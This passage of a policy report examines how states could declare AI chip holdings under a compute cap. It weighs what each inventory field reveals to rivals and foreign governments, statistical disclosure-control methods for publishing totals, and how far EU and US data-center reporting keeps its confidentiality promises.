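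Governments want to know who uses computing chips because chips in one country may serve firms in another. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* uses press releases and earnings calls to estimate a range for China's rentals, with known rentals as the lower bound and all the computing available for rent as the upper bound. A field in the inventory naming each user would let officials replace that range with a list of clients. It would also help American officials enforce their new rule on remote access.

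### Expansion and the rate of growth

Construction reveals much about expansion. In January 2026, Abilene had about 206 megawatts of IT power in operation and a 1-gigawatt substation close to completion. The next Stargate site, 20 kilometers away, had no computing running yet, but Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* already projected 1,400 megawatts and 3.6 million H100-equivalents there. Epoch AI's report on the Stargate sites projects 4.2 million for the same site, and the difference of 600,000 is larger than operator A's entire holding.

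Plans also change after outsiders have found them. OpenAI meant to expand Abilene to 2.1 gigawatts but then decided to put that capacity elsewhere. Microsoft took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. An up-to-date declaration would show whether a developer still intended to build, while a permit records only what it intended when it applied.

Rivals also cannot tell from power alone how much computing a firm will add. Epoch projects that the Omaha site's IT power will grow by two-thirds, from 237 to 395 megawatts, by the third quarter of 2028. It expects the site's computing to grow by a factor of four and a half over the same period, from 199,000 to 904,000 H100-equivalents, because newer chips do more with each watt. A competitor that saw the new building but not the planned chip model would badly underestimate the expansion.

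Repeated declarations would show how fast each operator was growing and how long it took to put delivered chips into operation. Outsiders can already track this roughly. Cleanview compared permits with later evidence and found that Abilene's third and fourth buildings had missed their planned completion date of March 2026. It also concluded that Amazon's New Carlisle site, built for Anthropic, had five times Abilene's capacity that month. Quarterly figures would make such comparisons routine and extend them to operators whose buildings nobody photographs. Subtracting one published total from the next can reveal similar information even when individual entries stay secret.

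### When two fields meet

Suppose operator D declares a site with 100 megawatts of power and 20,000 GB300s. Neither fact seems worth hiding, because a permit may already disclose the power and competitors can do little about chips D has already installed.

A competitor can combine the two figures to estimate how much D could add at short notice, even though D has left its planned additions blank. At 2.44 kilowatts each, D's chips need about 49 of the 83 megawatts available for computing. The rest could run another 14,000 GB300s, or about 36,000 H100-equivalents, which would raise D's total holding by more than a third without a new building or grid connection. With SemiAnalysis' lower figure for power per chip, there would be room for 27,000 more GB300s. The competitor might be wrong, because D could be keeping the power in reserve or using it for ordinary servers. If a second declaration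 listed more chips and the same power, expansion would be the likelier explanation for the spare power.

Outsiders could similarly combine a declared chip count with the electricity use that OpenAI has promised to publish for each site. If a site's chips would draw 100 megawatts at full load and the site averages 40 megawatts, well below the usual 60 to 80 percent of full load, some of the chips may be idle. A client negotiating a lease could use this to ask for a discount. The inference is uncertain, because maintenance or a slow installation could produce the same figure. Electricity use is also poor evidence of what the chips are computing. Scher and Thiergart expect it to be difficult to tell training from other work by power consumption, particularly if the operator wants to disguise the workload.

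### Which fields add most

The table ranks the fields by how much information each would add to existing estimates for a large operator, from 1 (most) to 7 (least). The ranking is a judgment, because there is no real declaration to study. An inference counts as documented if outsiders have already made it about a real site or country.

| Field | Rival | Foreign government | Evidence for the inference |
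|---|---|---|---|
| Planned additions | 1 | 5 | Documented for buildings and power; plausible for chip orders |
| User | 2 | 1 | Documented at single-tenant sites; often a guess elsewhere |
| Count | 3 | 3 | Documented, with wide margins |
| Chip model | 4 | 2 | Documented for chip type and national totals; plausible for supplier allocation |
| Site | 5 | 4 | Documented for large sites |
| Power | 6 | 6 | Documented, usually within a factor of 1.4 |
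| Operator | 7 | 7 | Documented |

The interests of rivals and foreign governments differ most over planned additions. A rival wants to know about them before the developer has bought the land, whereas a foreign government can usually wait until construction is visible in satellite images. The first building at the Abilene data center took about 16 months from land clearing to operation, which is ample warning for a state that wants to know when another state will approach a compute cap.

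Chip models matter more to a foreign government than to a competitor because they show how far a country depends on imports and how well export controls are working. A competitor can often guess the model from the owner and the date. The identity of the users matters most to a government because they may include military agencies or foreign firms, which satellite images don't show. Location also matters slightly more to a government than to a competitor. Harack and colleagues suggest that detailed location data may be very sensitive for armed forces and much less so for businesses.

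The order would change for a small operator. If operator E's 50,000 H100-equivalents were all GB300s, they would need only about 48 megawatts of IT power, well below the size at which Epoch expects to miss sites. Capacity is even harder to estimate in a shared building. In Atlanta, xAI occupies part of a data center with several tenants, so observers can't tell from the cooling equipment outside how much of the computing belongs to xAI. According to data published by Globaia, xAI's inventory there of 11,000 H100s and about 1,448 older A100s still became public, because Business Insider found the numbers in documents submitted to Develop Fulton, a local development agency. Without a filing like that, a declaration might be a competitor's first evidence of E's capacity, whereas for operator A it would correct an estimate that anyone can download.

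## What totals hide and what they give away

A state can declare combined totals instead of listing each firm's chips. Statistical offices have long used this method, called aggregation, to publish industry figures from returns that companies file in confidence. The *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025) says that a disclosure, the statistical offices' term for a leak, occurs when someone learns something new about a person or organization from released data. By that definition, a total can disclose a firm's holding without naming the firm.

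### Levels of detail

A state could total its chips by site, operator, region or chip type, or for the whole nation, every quarter or every year. Totals by site or operator protect very little. Most large sites have a single operator, so the site's total is that operator's figure.

A regional total hides each firm's figure only if several firms have built in the region. A total for one chip type can also reveal a single firm's figure. Google designs its own AI chips, so a national total for those chips would probably be close to Google's own.

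National totals combine the most firms, and the EU publishes its data center figures at that level. But two companies can hold most of a country's capacity. In 2016, Samsung and SK Hynix had 93 percent of South Korea's capacity to process silicon wafers into chips, according to Semiconductor Digest. The smaller of the two could have subtracted its own capacity from the national total and estimated the other's to within about 15 percent. A country with only two AI operators could not safely publish a total, since each could calculate the other's holding exactly.

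### Three tests before publication

Statistical offices use simple tests to decide whether a total is safe to publish. The formulas come from sdcTools' *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the same handbook. Let X be the total, N the number of firms in it, and x₁ and x₂ the largest and second-largest holdings. The table applies each test to the state with five operators and to its northern region, where A has 300,000 H100-equivalents, B has 80,000 and C has 10,000. The thresholds of 85 and 10 percent are illustrative.

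| Test | Withhold the total if | Nation (1,000,000) | North (390,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum number of contributors | N < 3 | 5 firms: publish | 3 firms: publish |
| Dominance rule, two firms and 85% | x₁ + x₂ > 0.85X | 65%: publish | 97%: withhold |
| p-percent rule, p = 10 | X − x₁ − x₂ < 0.10x₁ | 350,000 against 40,000: publish | 10,000 against 30,000: withhold |

The minimum is usually three firms per total because, with only two, either firm could subtract its own figure and find the other's. With three, a firm needs some outside knowledge to work out another's exact figure, but may not need any to estimate it closely.

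In the north, B subtracts its own 80,000 from the total of 390,000 and learns that A has at most 310,000, which is only 3.3 percent above A's true holding. The p-percent rule prevents this kind of estimate. The left side of its formula is the second-largest firm's overestimate of the largest firm's holding, and the total is unsafe if this is less than p percent of that holding. Nationally, B's subtraction gives 750,000 for A, which is 87.5 percent too high.

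Some offices apply the dominance rule to the largest firm alone. With a limit of 90 percent, that version would allow the northern total, because A has only 77 percent of it. sdcTools calls this approach inadequate because it ignores what the second-largest firm knows. The two-firm version corrects this but withholds some totals unnecessarily, so the chapter recommends the p-percent rule.

The usual derivation of the p-percent rule assumes that firms know little about each other. According to *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter on the techniques US agencies use, it supposes that a firm can estimate a rival's figure only to within 100 percent, so anywhere from zero to double the true value. That is too generous for large data centers, since Epoch AI's power estimates are usually within a factor of 1.4. A variant called the pq rule lets an office assume better prior knowledge, q. A total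 is then unsafe if

(q/100) × (X − x₁ − x₂) < (p/100) × x₁

With q at 40, the national total still passes. B could also subtract outside estimates of C, D and E, but errors of 40 percent on their combined 350,000 would put its estimate of A's holding off by as much as 140,000. B could estimate A's holding about as well from satellite images of A's buildings. In the north, the same subtraction gives an estimate within 4,000 of A's true figure, an error of 1.3 percent.

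Other readers may know more than any one operator does. A chip supplier that had fully equipped B, C, D and E could subtract their 600,000 from the national total and learn how many chips A has, including any A bought elsewhere. If A, B, C and D all announced their exact chip counts to investors, anyone could work out E's 50,000 in the same way. No fixed minimum number of contributors prevents this, as sdcTools shows with a group of 100 companies of which 99 publish their figures.

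An office also has to decide who counts as one contributor. A regional total for four data centers doesn't hide the owner's capacity if the same company owns all four, so the office should count them as one contributor before applying the test. Tenants make this harder, because three operators in a region might all rent their chips to one AI company. The regional total would then show that company's capacity there, even though the total passed a test based on owners.

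Firms can agree to publication despite the risk. The p-percent test then applies to the largest firm that hasn't consented. If A consented in the north, the office would check B. A could subtract its own 300,000 and estimate B at 90,000, which is 12.5 percent too high, so the total would pass with p set at 10. A's consent alone would therefore let the office publish a figure it would otherwise have to withhold. In foreign trade statistics, offices go further and protect only firms that ask. Neither approach is safe against collusion, because firms that want to watch each other's capacity will readily consent.

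Both chapters advise offices to keep the value of p secret. In an example from *Methods for Tabular Data*, readers know that an office uses 20 percent and can calculate from other published figures that a hidden total lies between 80 and 120, so the total must be 100. This secrecy would be hard to keep in a compute agreement, because the governments would have to negotiate the rule and each would want to know how the other applied it.

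### Why one hidden total requires another

Withholding the northern total isn't enough if readers can reconstruct it. Suppose the state has two other regions, with the following holdings in thousands of H100-equivalents.

| Region | A | B | C | D | E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 300 | 80 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 390 |
| South | 50 | 90 | 100 | 50 | 20 | 310 |
| East | 50 | 80 | 90 | 50 | 30 | 300 |
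| Nation | 400 | 250 | 200 | 100 | 50 | 1,000 |

The southern and eastern totals pass the p-percent rule. But if the state publishes them along with the national total, anyone can subtract them from it to find the withheld regional total (1,000,000 − 310,000 − 300,000 = 390,000). The state therefore has to withhold a second regional total, even though that one would be safe to publish on its own. Statisticians call this complementary suppression. If the state withholds the eastern total as well, readers learn only that the two withheld regions have 690,000 together.

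The test for whether this is sufficient uses U, the gap between a hidden total and the highest value that readers can't rule out. Under the p-percent rule, U must satisfy

U ≥ (p/100) × x₁ − (X − x₁ − x₂)

With p at 10, U for the north must be at least 20,000. U is zero when only the north is hidden and 300,000 when the east is hidden too. A reader who could estimate the east from satellite images to within a factor of 1.4 could still only narrow the north to between 270,000 and 476,000, so U would be 86,000.

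The calculation gets much harder if the state also breaks each region down by chip type. Every row and column then gives readers another equation, so an office that hides one entry in a row or column must hide at least one more there. A hidden figure may still be too easy to estimate, so offices use software to find the range of possible values for each. They must also test the sum of the hidden entries, because readers can work it out by subtraction. The combined 690,000 passes this test, since B's best estimate of A's 350,000 would be 530,000.

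These methods, designed to protect firms, hide the totals a verifier would most want. The north, which has 39 percent of the country's chips and three-quarters of A's, is the first region removed from the table.

### Subtracting the previous total

Even a national total that passes every test can reveal a single firm's expansion when the state publishes the next one. Suppose that the total rises from 1,000,000 to 1,060,000 in a quarter when only D adds chips. Subtracting one from the other gives D's expansion exactly. This is differencing, and it works because a change in the total is the sum of the operators' changes:

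X(new) − X(old) = Σ [xᵢ(new) − xᵢ(old)]

When four of the five terms are zero, the change in the total equals the fifth. Both totals pass the p-percent rule easily, but the rule applies to sums, not to the difference between them. Combining two safe totals always produces another safe total, as *Methods for Tabular Data* explains, but subtracting one from another may not.

To make this inference, the reader has to know that only D expanded. Satellite images might show a new building at D's site and no construction anywhere else. Competitors have an advantage because each knows its own change exactly. The inference can still be wrong, because the total would also have risen by 60,000 if D had added 80,000 chips while C retired 20,000.

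An office can guard against this by testing the change as if it were a separate total. D's quarter would fail because only D contributed to the change. Publishing yearly figures may help. If D adds 60,000 in the first quarter, A 40,000 in the second, B 30,000 in the third and C 20,000 in the fourth, the yearly rise of 150,000 passes with p at 10. A's best estimate of D's expansion would be 110,000, almost double the true figure. But a year is a long time to wait if the state is approaching its cap, and at that rate this state would have only 50,000 left.

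Differencing also works between figures for the same date. Suppose one agency publishes the national total while another, under a different law, publishes a total for operators with more than 75,000 H100-equivalents. The difference is E's holding. An office can prevent this only if it knows what every other agency is publishing.

### Rounding, delay and bands

Rounding makes subtraction less informative. If the state rounds to the nearest 50,000, the two quarterly totals become 1,000,000 and 1,050,000, and D's expansion could be anything from almost nothing to 100,000. Regional figures that an office rounds separately may no longer add up to the rounded national total. Controlled rounding rounds the figures so that they still add up, though *Methods for Tabular Data* notes that it isn't common among US agencies.

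Rounding to the nearest unit can hide a breach of a cap. If the cap is 1,200,000 H100-equivalents and totals are rounded to the nearest 100,000, a state with 1,240,000 would report 1,200,000 and appear to comply. Always rounding up to a multiple of a number that divides the cap evenly, such as 50,000, prevents this. The reported total would then exceed the cap exactly when the true total does.

Bands work the same way if one band ends exactly at the cap. A state that reported "900,000 to 1,200,000" in both quarters would reveal nothing about D's expansion, and any breach would put it in a higher band. The broadest useful bands are "within the cap" and "over the cap", but they give the verifier no warning as the state approaches the limit.

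Publishing the total late makes it less useful to rivals without altering the figure. If the state published each quarter's total a year late, competitors could still calculate that D had added 60,000 chips, but too late to bid against it for land or clients. A breach would also go unnoticed for a year. This is a reason to delay only the public figure and give the verifier the current one.

### Why noise and a cap don't mix

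Offices can also change the figures slightly before releasing them. Hundepool and colleagues say such methods deliberately "falsify the data before publication". That is a strange thing to ask of a state that is formally declaring its figures to be true, and it also has a practical drawback.

An older technique multiplies each company's figure by a random number near 1.1 or 0.9. The errors largely cancel out in a total for thousands of similar firms, but not in a total for five firms where the largest has 40 percent of the chips. For companies A through E, multipliers of exactly 1.1 or 0.9 would typically make the national total wrong by about 52,000 H100-equivalents. If all five multipliers were 1.1, a state with 1,100,000 would report 1,210,000 and appear to have broken the agreement.

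Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical limit on how much a noisy figure can reveal. Take any two inventories, x and x′, that differ only in one operator's entry. A publishing method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ S]

When ε is small, the published result is almost as likely with one inventory as with the other, so readers can learn little about that operator. The standard method for a total is to add noise from a Laplace distribution, which peaks sharply at zero and falls off equally on both sides. The average size of the error is Δ/ε, where Δ is the most that one operator's entry could change the total.

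In a census, one person changes a count by one, so the noise can be tiny compared with a city's population, but a single operator can change a compute total by a large amount. Hiding whether A has 400,000 H100-equivalents or none requires a Δ of at least 400,000, and with ε at 1 the average error is then 400,000. A state with 1,000,000 would appear to exceed its cap of 1,200,000 about 30 percent of the time, and a state with 1,220,000 would appear to comply 48 percent of the time.

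The state could instead hide only changes of up to 60,000, enough to conceal D's expansion but not A's size. The compliant state would then seem to exceed the cap less than 2 percent of the time, but the state with 1,220,000 would still pass 36 percent of the time. To reduce that 36 percent to 1 percent, a verifier would have to reject any published figure above about 965,000. States would in effect have to leave almost a fifth of their allowance unused.

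Repeated releases also weaken the protection. Four quarterly releases with an ε of 1 each guarantee only an ε of 4 for the year, and averaging them would remove some of the noise if holdings had barely changed. The verifier also has to trust whoever draws the random number. A state with 1,220,000 could publish 1,180,000 and attribute any later discrepancy to the noise.

### How chipmakers pool their own figures

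The semiconductor industry has decades of experience compiling totals from figures that a few large competitors submit voluntarily. World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS), a nonprofit, reports on chip sales for more than 150 products in four regions. According to WSTS's *Basic Principles of Data Collection and Report Generation*, a company that submits its figures on time receives the consolidated report, which gives members an incentive to take part.

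WSTS never sees a member's revenue. Its *General Principles* says that three outside firms with the qualifications of public accountants collect the data. One handles Japanese members, another handles European members, and the third handles the rest and compiles the world total. WSTS's *Information Management* bars competitors at its meetings from exchanging information on matters such as future prices and inventories, but it doesn't give a minimum number of contributors for each published figure. SEMI, a trade association for suppliers of chipmaking equipment and materials, has a similar arrangement. Its *data collection methodology* says that an independent financial firm checks companies' submissions for accuracy and confidentiality and sends SEMI only summaries.

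These arrangements keep individual returns secret, but a total can still expose a dominant firm. In 2004, WSTS merged its category for programmable logic chips with another because Xilinx and Altera, which together had more than 90 percent of sales of those chips, were concerned about exposure. *SIA committed to data programs, says chief* cites an article in which Bill McClean, president of the research firm IC Insights, recalled the change.

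Microprocessors had the same problem, and AMD withdrew from WSTS in late 2011, followed by Intel in early 2012. Intel alone had more than 80 percent of microprocessor sales, according to EE Times' *Intel, AMD pull out of WSTS*. Both companies said only that membership no longer suited them. Analysts speculated that the totals exposed too much, according to *Chip sales slipped 2.7% in January*, and that explanation is consistent with Intel's large share. WSTS began estimating the two companies' sales. McClean said the microprocessor figures would be "pure guessing" without the two companies and suggested merging a few categories to bring at least Intel back.

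The quarterly SICAS statistics on wafer capacity are a closer parallel to a compute declaration because they measured what firms could produce. They ended after TSMC and UMC, Taiwan's two big contract chipmakers, stopped taking part in 2011. TSMC told EE Times that it considered detailed capacity data, such as the breakdown by technology, a trade secret. UMC then left because it would have been the only Taiwanese company of its kind in the survey, and the results "would have reflected a data pool of one". EE Times' *SIA pulls plug on fab capacity report* (2012) gives McClean's estimate that SICAS coverage had fallen from 88 percent of world capacity in the 1990s to 57 percent.

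UMC's explanation is good evidence that one firm's departure can make a total unsafe for the next firm. But the secrecy was only partial. TSMC wanted to withhold the detail, and both companies continued to publish capacity figures in their financial reports. Design & Reuse's *IC capacity utilization declined in 3Q 2011* (2011) found that adding these figures back made the totals more comparable with earlier ones.

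WSTS survived its losses, and the World Semiconductor Council still relied on its data in a June 2026 joint statement that put worldwide chip sales in 2025 at $795.6 billion (WSC, 2026). Estimates for missing companies are acceptable in a sales statistic because its readers mainly want to know how the market is doing, but a compute cap can't depend on an estimate for operator A.

A reporting law would stop operators from dropping out, but it wouldn't remove their reason for wanting to. sdcTools warns that when a survey is compulsory, a company that expects a published table to expose it may submit inaccurate figures. Poor protection could therefore make a compute declaration less accurate.

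### An inspector cannot visit a total

Statistical offices can publish totals because readers generally trust them to have added up honest returns. The verifier of a compute declaration does not trust the declaring state in this way, and can test almost nothing from a total.

Suppose again that D has 320,000 H100-equivalents instead of the 100,000 it reported. With a list of operators and sites, an inspector could visit D, count the chips and find the discrepancy. If the state declared only the national total of 1,000,000, a count of 320,000 at D would be consistent with the declaration, since the other operators might have 680,000 between them. The inspector would have to count the chips at four of the five operators before the sum exceeded the declared total. Without a list, the inspector would first have to find their sites.

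A list also lets inspectors check a sample of the entries, which they can't do with a total. If a state declared 50 sites and 5 were false, an inspector who visited 10 at random would have a 69 percent chance of reaching at least one of the false ones. The state wouldn't know in advance which sites the inspector would choose, so it would have to worry about all of them.

Completeness is even harder to check from a total. If satellite images show a large data center that isn't on a state's site list, the verifier has found either a violation or an error that the state must explain. If the state declared only a total, it can reply that the total already included the building. Even detailed photographs of undeclared operator F's facilities, which hold 220,000 H100-equivalents, would not contradict the declaration.

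The verifier could still compare the total with independent estimates of chip imports or power use, but the margins of error on those estimates are often larger than 20,000 chips, the amount by which F's chips put the state over its cap. Aggregation alone therefore protects the operators by making the declaration impossible to check. If the public sees only totals, someone else has to see the entries behind them, unless the state can prove the total is correct without revealing those entries.

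## Legal promises of confidentiality and how they have fared

If the public may see only totals, the simplest arrangement is for operators to give the full list to their government, which keeps it secret. Legal confidentiality is a government's promise, usually written into a law or regulation, to use firms' data only for stated purposes. Unlike aggregation, it lets officials check individual entries, but the protection depends entirely on what happens to the list after operators submit it.

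Suppose D has told its government in confidence that it will add 60,000 chips at a particular site next year. The plan could still get out by legal means. A journalist or a rival could request the file under a freedom of information law, and the agency could refuse only if an exemption applied. A court could overrule that refusal. Legislators could demand the file for an inquiry, or repeal the secrecy rule. Another agency, such as an export-control office, could use its own powers to obtain the data for a purpose D never agreed to. A later government would inherit all of D's earlier returns and could change the policy on keeping them confidential.

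Delay helps D with some of these. A lawsuit over access can take years, and by then the new chips would be running. Delay does much less to protect the names of D's clients.

### The EU database

The European Union has collected figures from individual data centers since September 2024. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1364* (2024), which fills in details of the Energy Efficiency Directive of 2023, requires operators to report every year on each data center whose computing equipment has an installed power demand of at least 500 kilowatts.

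The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough that the database should include many sites too small to matter to a compute cap. At 2.44 kilowatts per chip, 500 kilowatts would run about 200 of Nvidia's GB300s, whereas the 5,000 chips that Scher and Thiergart call a small-to-medium holding would need about 12 megawatts.

Each return lists the owner, operator, municipality, installed power, floor area and energy used. That covers the operator, site and power, which are three of the seven fields of a compute declaration. Operators do not report the number or models of their AI chips. They report a measure of server capacity, but the benchmark behind it doesn't capture the performance of AI chips, according to DIGITALEUROPE (2024), a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta.

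The public sees only totals for each member state and for the whole EU. A member state can see the returns from its own territory, and the Commission can see all of them. Article 5(5) obliges both to keep the figures for individual data centers confidential. It also classes those figures as commercial information under two EU laws, on access to EU documents and on access to environmental information. This gives officials a ready ground for refusing requests for a particular site's figures.

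### Where the secrecy clause came from

The Commission's first draft, in December 2023, already limited publication to totals. DIGITALEUROPE replied in January 2024 that this might not be enough, because competitors and campaign groups could still request the underlying returns. It proposed a new paragraph making all the returns confidential, and Microsoft proposed the same text. The Commission's final version contained the paragraph almost word for word, as Schmidt and Joyner showed in *How Big Tech wrote secrecy into EU law* (April 2026). AlgorithmWatch's *Copy, paste, govern*, which presents joint research with the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory, traces the regulation's explanatory recital 12 to the same proposals.

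DIGITALEUROPE also wanted the Commission and member states to erase each return after using it, and within two years at the latest, but the final regulation has no such rule. Erasure is the best protection a firm could have against disclosure by a future government, since nobody can release a file that no longer exists. But it would suit a compute agreement badly, because if a verifier began to suspect in the fourth year that D had been underreporting since the first, the early returns would be gone.

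The association gave two main reasons for secrecy. A competitor that knew the number of racks could work out what hardware a cloud company used and what services it ran, and publishing several indicators together would increase that risk. Attackers could also use figures for electricity use and data traffic to identify strategically important sites.

The estimate of operator D's spare power showed that the point about combined indicators is sound. That point matters most for small sites, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to measure.

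The Commission told Schmidt and Joyner that confidentiality had always been part of its proposal. An official, speaking anonymously, added that the Commission had analyzed the comments it received and adopted a text reflecting them. Both accounts can be true, because the draft restricted publication to totals, while industry proposed the explicit protection against access requests. According to people close to the matter, the Commission also feared that operators would stop reporting if it published figures for each site. Microsoft said it supported greater transparency but wanted to protect confidential business information.

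A promise made at one level of government can also spread to others. AlgorithmWatch cites research by the German groups LobbyControl and Campact, which found that Microsoft, Google, Amazon and the trade association Bitkom had lobbied Germany to treat data on individual sites as business secrets, arguing that this would bring German rules into line with the EU's.

### Whether the clause is lawful

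The directive requires member states to make data center owners and operators publish specified information about their sites, except where laws on trade secrets and confidentiality protect it. But the 2024 regulation treats every figure for an individual site as protected. AlgorithmWatch objects that the regulation is a delegated act and so cannot contradict the directive it implements. Kristina Irion, who teaches information law at the University of Amsterdam, told Schmidt and Joyner that officials should decide case by case what deserves protection.

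In recital 12, the Commission relies on the directive's exception for trade secrets and on a separate provision that the database be public "on an aggregated level". The aggregation provision is a good reason for the database to display only totals. It is a weaker reason to refuse a request for one site's electricity use, because a figure does not become a trade secret by being in a database. The regulation is also not entirely consistent, since under recital 6 operators should still publish the required information as well as send it to the database.

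Critics also rely on the Aarhus Convention, a treaty that gives the public access to environmental information. Ten legal scholars told Schmidt and Joyner that the clause could violate EU transparency rules. Luc Lavrysen, a former president of Belgium's Constitutional Court, said it clearly violated them. Jerzy Jendrośka, who spent 19 years on the body that oversees the convention, could not recall a comparable case in two decades.

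These are experts' opinions, and a court might disagree. But both access laws that the clause invokes require officials to consider the public interest before withholding commercial information. A court could therefore order the release of a site's figures even though the regulation classes them as confidential.

In a compute declaration, the power field would be the most exposed to such a challenge, because electricity use is obviously connected to the environment. It would be much harder to argue that the name of D's largest client is environmental information. A government that wanted its promise to hold up in court could therefore firmly protect information about customers and planned additions but allow disclosure of the power figures, which outsiders can often estimate anyway.

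### Reporting under the promise

By April 2026, about 770 data centers had reported, only 36 percent of those eligible, according to EU data cited by Schmidt and Joyner. That implies nearly 1,400 had not reported. The Commission considered only 80 percent of the reported data accurate and reliable.

The low reporting rate weakens the Commission's case for secrecy but doesn't refute it. Most operators did not report, even though they had a legal duty to do so and a promise of confidentiality. Perhaps even fewer would have reported if the Commission had planned to publish their figures. No comparable group of European operators had to report without such a promise, so the data can't show whether confidentiality increased reporting.

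Secrecy may also have been only part of the problem. DIGITALEUROPE had complained that operators would have to report at short notice on measures nobody had consulted them about. Colocation operators also depended on their tenants, who own the servers and may not want to tell the operator what they have installed. The government's promise of confidentiality does not cover what tenants tell operators. The regulation let colocation operators collect the figures through an anonymous internal system, and for the first two reporting periods they could submit incomplete server data if they stated how much of the floor area it covered.

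Uptime Institute proposes that whoever runs the computing equipment, rather than the landlord, should report its capacity directly to the database under an anonymous identifier, with a threshold of perhaps 100 to 250 kilowatts. For a compute declaration, this would let an AI company that rents space report its chips without disclosing them to the building's owner. The government would need a confidential key linking identifiers to companies so that it knew whom to question. It could check for missing tenants by comparing the tenants' total reported power with the supply to the building.

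The reporting rate also counts sites rather than computing capacity. If only operator A reported in the five-operator example, the reporting rate would be 20 percent, but the report would cover 40 percent of the chips. The 770 European sites might include most of the largest data centers, or very few of them. A compute agreement would have to measure coverage in chips.

### The rating scheme of September 2026

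Thirty-five members of the European Parliament (MEPs) asked the Commission on May 19, 2026, to delete the clause, Joyner and Schmidt reported in *MEPs demand Commission scrap 'unlawful' secrecy on data centre environmental footprint* (2026). They argued that the public needed to know the environmental impact of individual sites, particularly when the Commission wanted to triple data center capacity within five years. They also objected to an email in which a senior Commission official told national authorities that they were obliged to keep all such figures confidential. The MEPs thought this did not properly balance commercial secrecy against the public interest.

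The Commission was already revising the rules. Its April draft proposed exempting the information on a new public label from Article 5(5), according to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026). The Commission kept that approach in the version it adopted on September 21. From August 2027, the database is to issue an annual label for each site that has reported. The rest of a site's return would stay confidential.

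| On the public label | Still confidential for each site |
|---|---|
| Power usage effectiveness (PUE), with a grade from A to G | Total electricity use |
| Water usage effectiveness (WUE), with a grade from A to G | Total water use |
| Renewable and nuclear energy supply | Installed IT power |
| Services to the grid and readiness to reuse waste heat | Floor area |

A site needs a PUE of 1.15 or less, or a WUE of 0.1 or less, to get an A, according to National Law Review (2026). The scheme does not provide for publishing a site's total electricity consumption, according to Infocom, a Greek trade publication. Data centers that serve only a member state's defense and civil protection do not have to report these figures. Operators will stop reporting data traffic, one of the indicators that DIGITALEUROPE had considered most sensitive.

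The label mostly shows ratios, which hide a site's size, but a reader with one more figure may be able to recover it. WUE is the number of liters of water a site uses for each kilowatt-hour its computing equipment consumes. Suppose a label gives a WUE of 0.5 and the local water company discloses that the site used 200 million liters that year:

200,000,000 liters ÷ 0.5 liters per kWh = 400,000,000 kWh

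That averages about 46 megawatts for the computing equipment over the 8,760 hours in a year. The reader would have worked out a confidential figure from two public ones, provided that both figures covered the same water.

The PUE would also help, but less. For a site with 100 megawatts of total power, Epoch AI's method gives about 36,000 GB300s if the PUE is 1.15 and 29,000 if it is 1.4. A published PUE would narrow that range but leave some uncertainty, because it would be a yearly average and chip capacity depends on the peak.

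*EU's First-Ever Data Centre Rating Scheme Overlooks Engineering And Geographic Realities* (Peters, 2026) presents the position of the trade association CCIA Europe, which objected to the rating method rather than to the loss of secrecy. It complained that sites in Finland and southern Spain would be rated on the same scale despite their different climates. Firms may therefore also resist publication because they fear an unfair comparison, even when the figure would be of no use to competitors.

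Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had two months to object to the regulation but could not amend it. WeMove Europe's *Write to MEPs* (2026) urged supporters to ask for an objection, particularly to Article 5(5). In Parliament's industry committee on November 10, the Spanish Social Democrat Nicolás González Casares called for consumption figures for every site, according to Miljö & Utveckling's *EU-parlamentariker ifrågasätter datacentersekretess*. The scrutiny period was still open then. If it began on September 21, it ended around November 21. It is unclear whether either institution objected.

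An objection would have been awkward for the critics because it would have blocked both the label and the revised clause, leaving the stricter 2024 clause in force until the Commission proposed something else.

The Commission adopted the clause in March 2024 and narrowed it 30 months later, which shows operators how soon a promise can change. The change was modest, and operators will know about it before they submit the figures for the first labels. But the 2024 clause would not prevent a later revision from going further. The clause binds only the Commission and member states, so operators can publish their own figures, as OpenAI has promised to do for electricity.

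### American surveys of data centers

The United States is at an earlier stage. In March 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the Department of Energy's statistical agency, began three voluntary pilot studies. It identified 196 companies with data centers in Texas, Washington state, and the Northern Virginia and Washington, D.C. area (EIA, 2026). It planned to ask each company about the electricity consumption, servers, cooling and other features of at least one data center, so the pilots were a test of the questions rather than an inventory.

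Senator Elizabeth Warren had written to support a mandatory annual survey. EIA administrator Tristan Abbey replied on April 9 that the pilots had to be voluntary under the procedure the agency had used to approve them (EIA, 2026). He had asked for responses by May and expected to finish a second round, in at least three more states, by September 30. The agency then planned to develop a mandatory survey, which would first have to go through public notice and comment.

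Abbey also said that the agency could use the pilot data in research reports and other publications. An operator deciding whether to answer would want to know how much detail these would contain. The number of companies that answered would be useful evidence of how willing American operators are to report without a legal duty.

The EIA had reason to proceed slowly. In 2024, it used emergency authority to begin a survey of cryptocurrency miners, whose data centers also use a lot of electricity. The industry sued, claiming that the survey was rushed and invasive, and the EIA halted it, according to a Reuters report by Kearney. In a settlement, the agency agreed to destroy the answers it had received and to seek public comment before trying again.

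The miners' case shows that a court can protect firms' data as well as expose it. It also suggests that a government rushing to compile its first compute declaration could lose time by skipping the usual procedure. If operator B won a similar order the week before the state's figures were due, the declaration would be missing a quarter of its chips.

### Chip suppliers and computing clusters

In September 2021, during a worldwide chip shortage, the US Commerce Department published a voluntary questionnaire for companies that made or bought chips, with a deadline of November 8. The department asked chipmakers to name the three largest customers for each product, report their inventory and say whether they planned to add capacity. These questions resemble the user, count and planned-additions fields of a compute declaration.

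Companies could mark answers as confidential if they also supplied a public version. Participation was voluntary, but Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo warned that she had other tools if companies did not cooperate. South Korea's government raised its chipmakers' concerns with Washington. Samsung and Taiwan's TSMC had particular reason to worry because a leak in Washington could have helped Intel, their American competitor.

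TSMC answered by the deadline but said it had disclosed no data about specific customers. South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix reportedly withheld customer details too. The department received more than 150 responses and published combined findings in January 2022. The best-known finding was that chip buyers' median stock had fallen from 40 days' supply in 2019 to less than 5 in 2021. The missing customer names had little effect on that calculation, but they would matter much more to a verifier trying to find out who used each chip.

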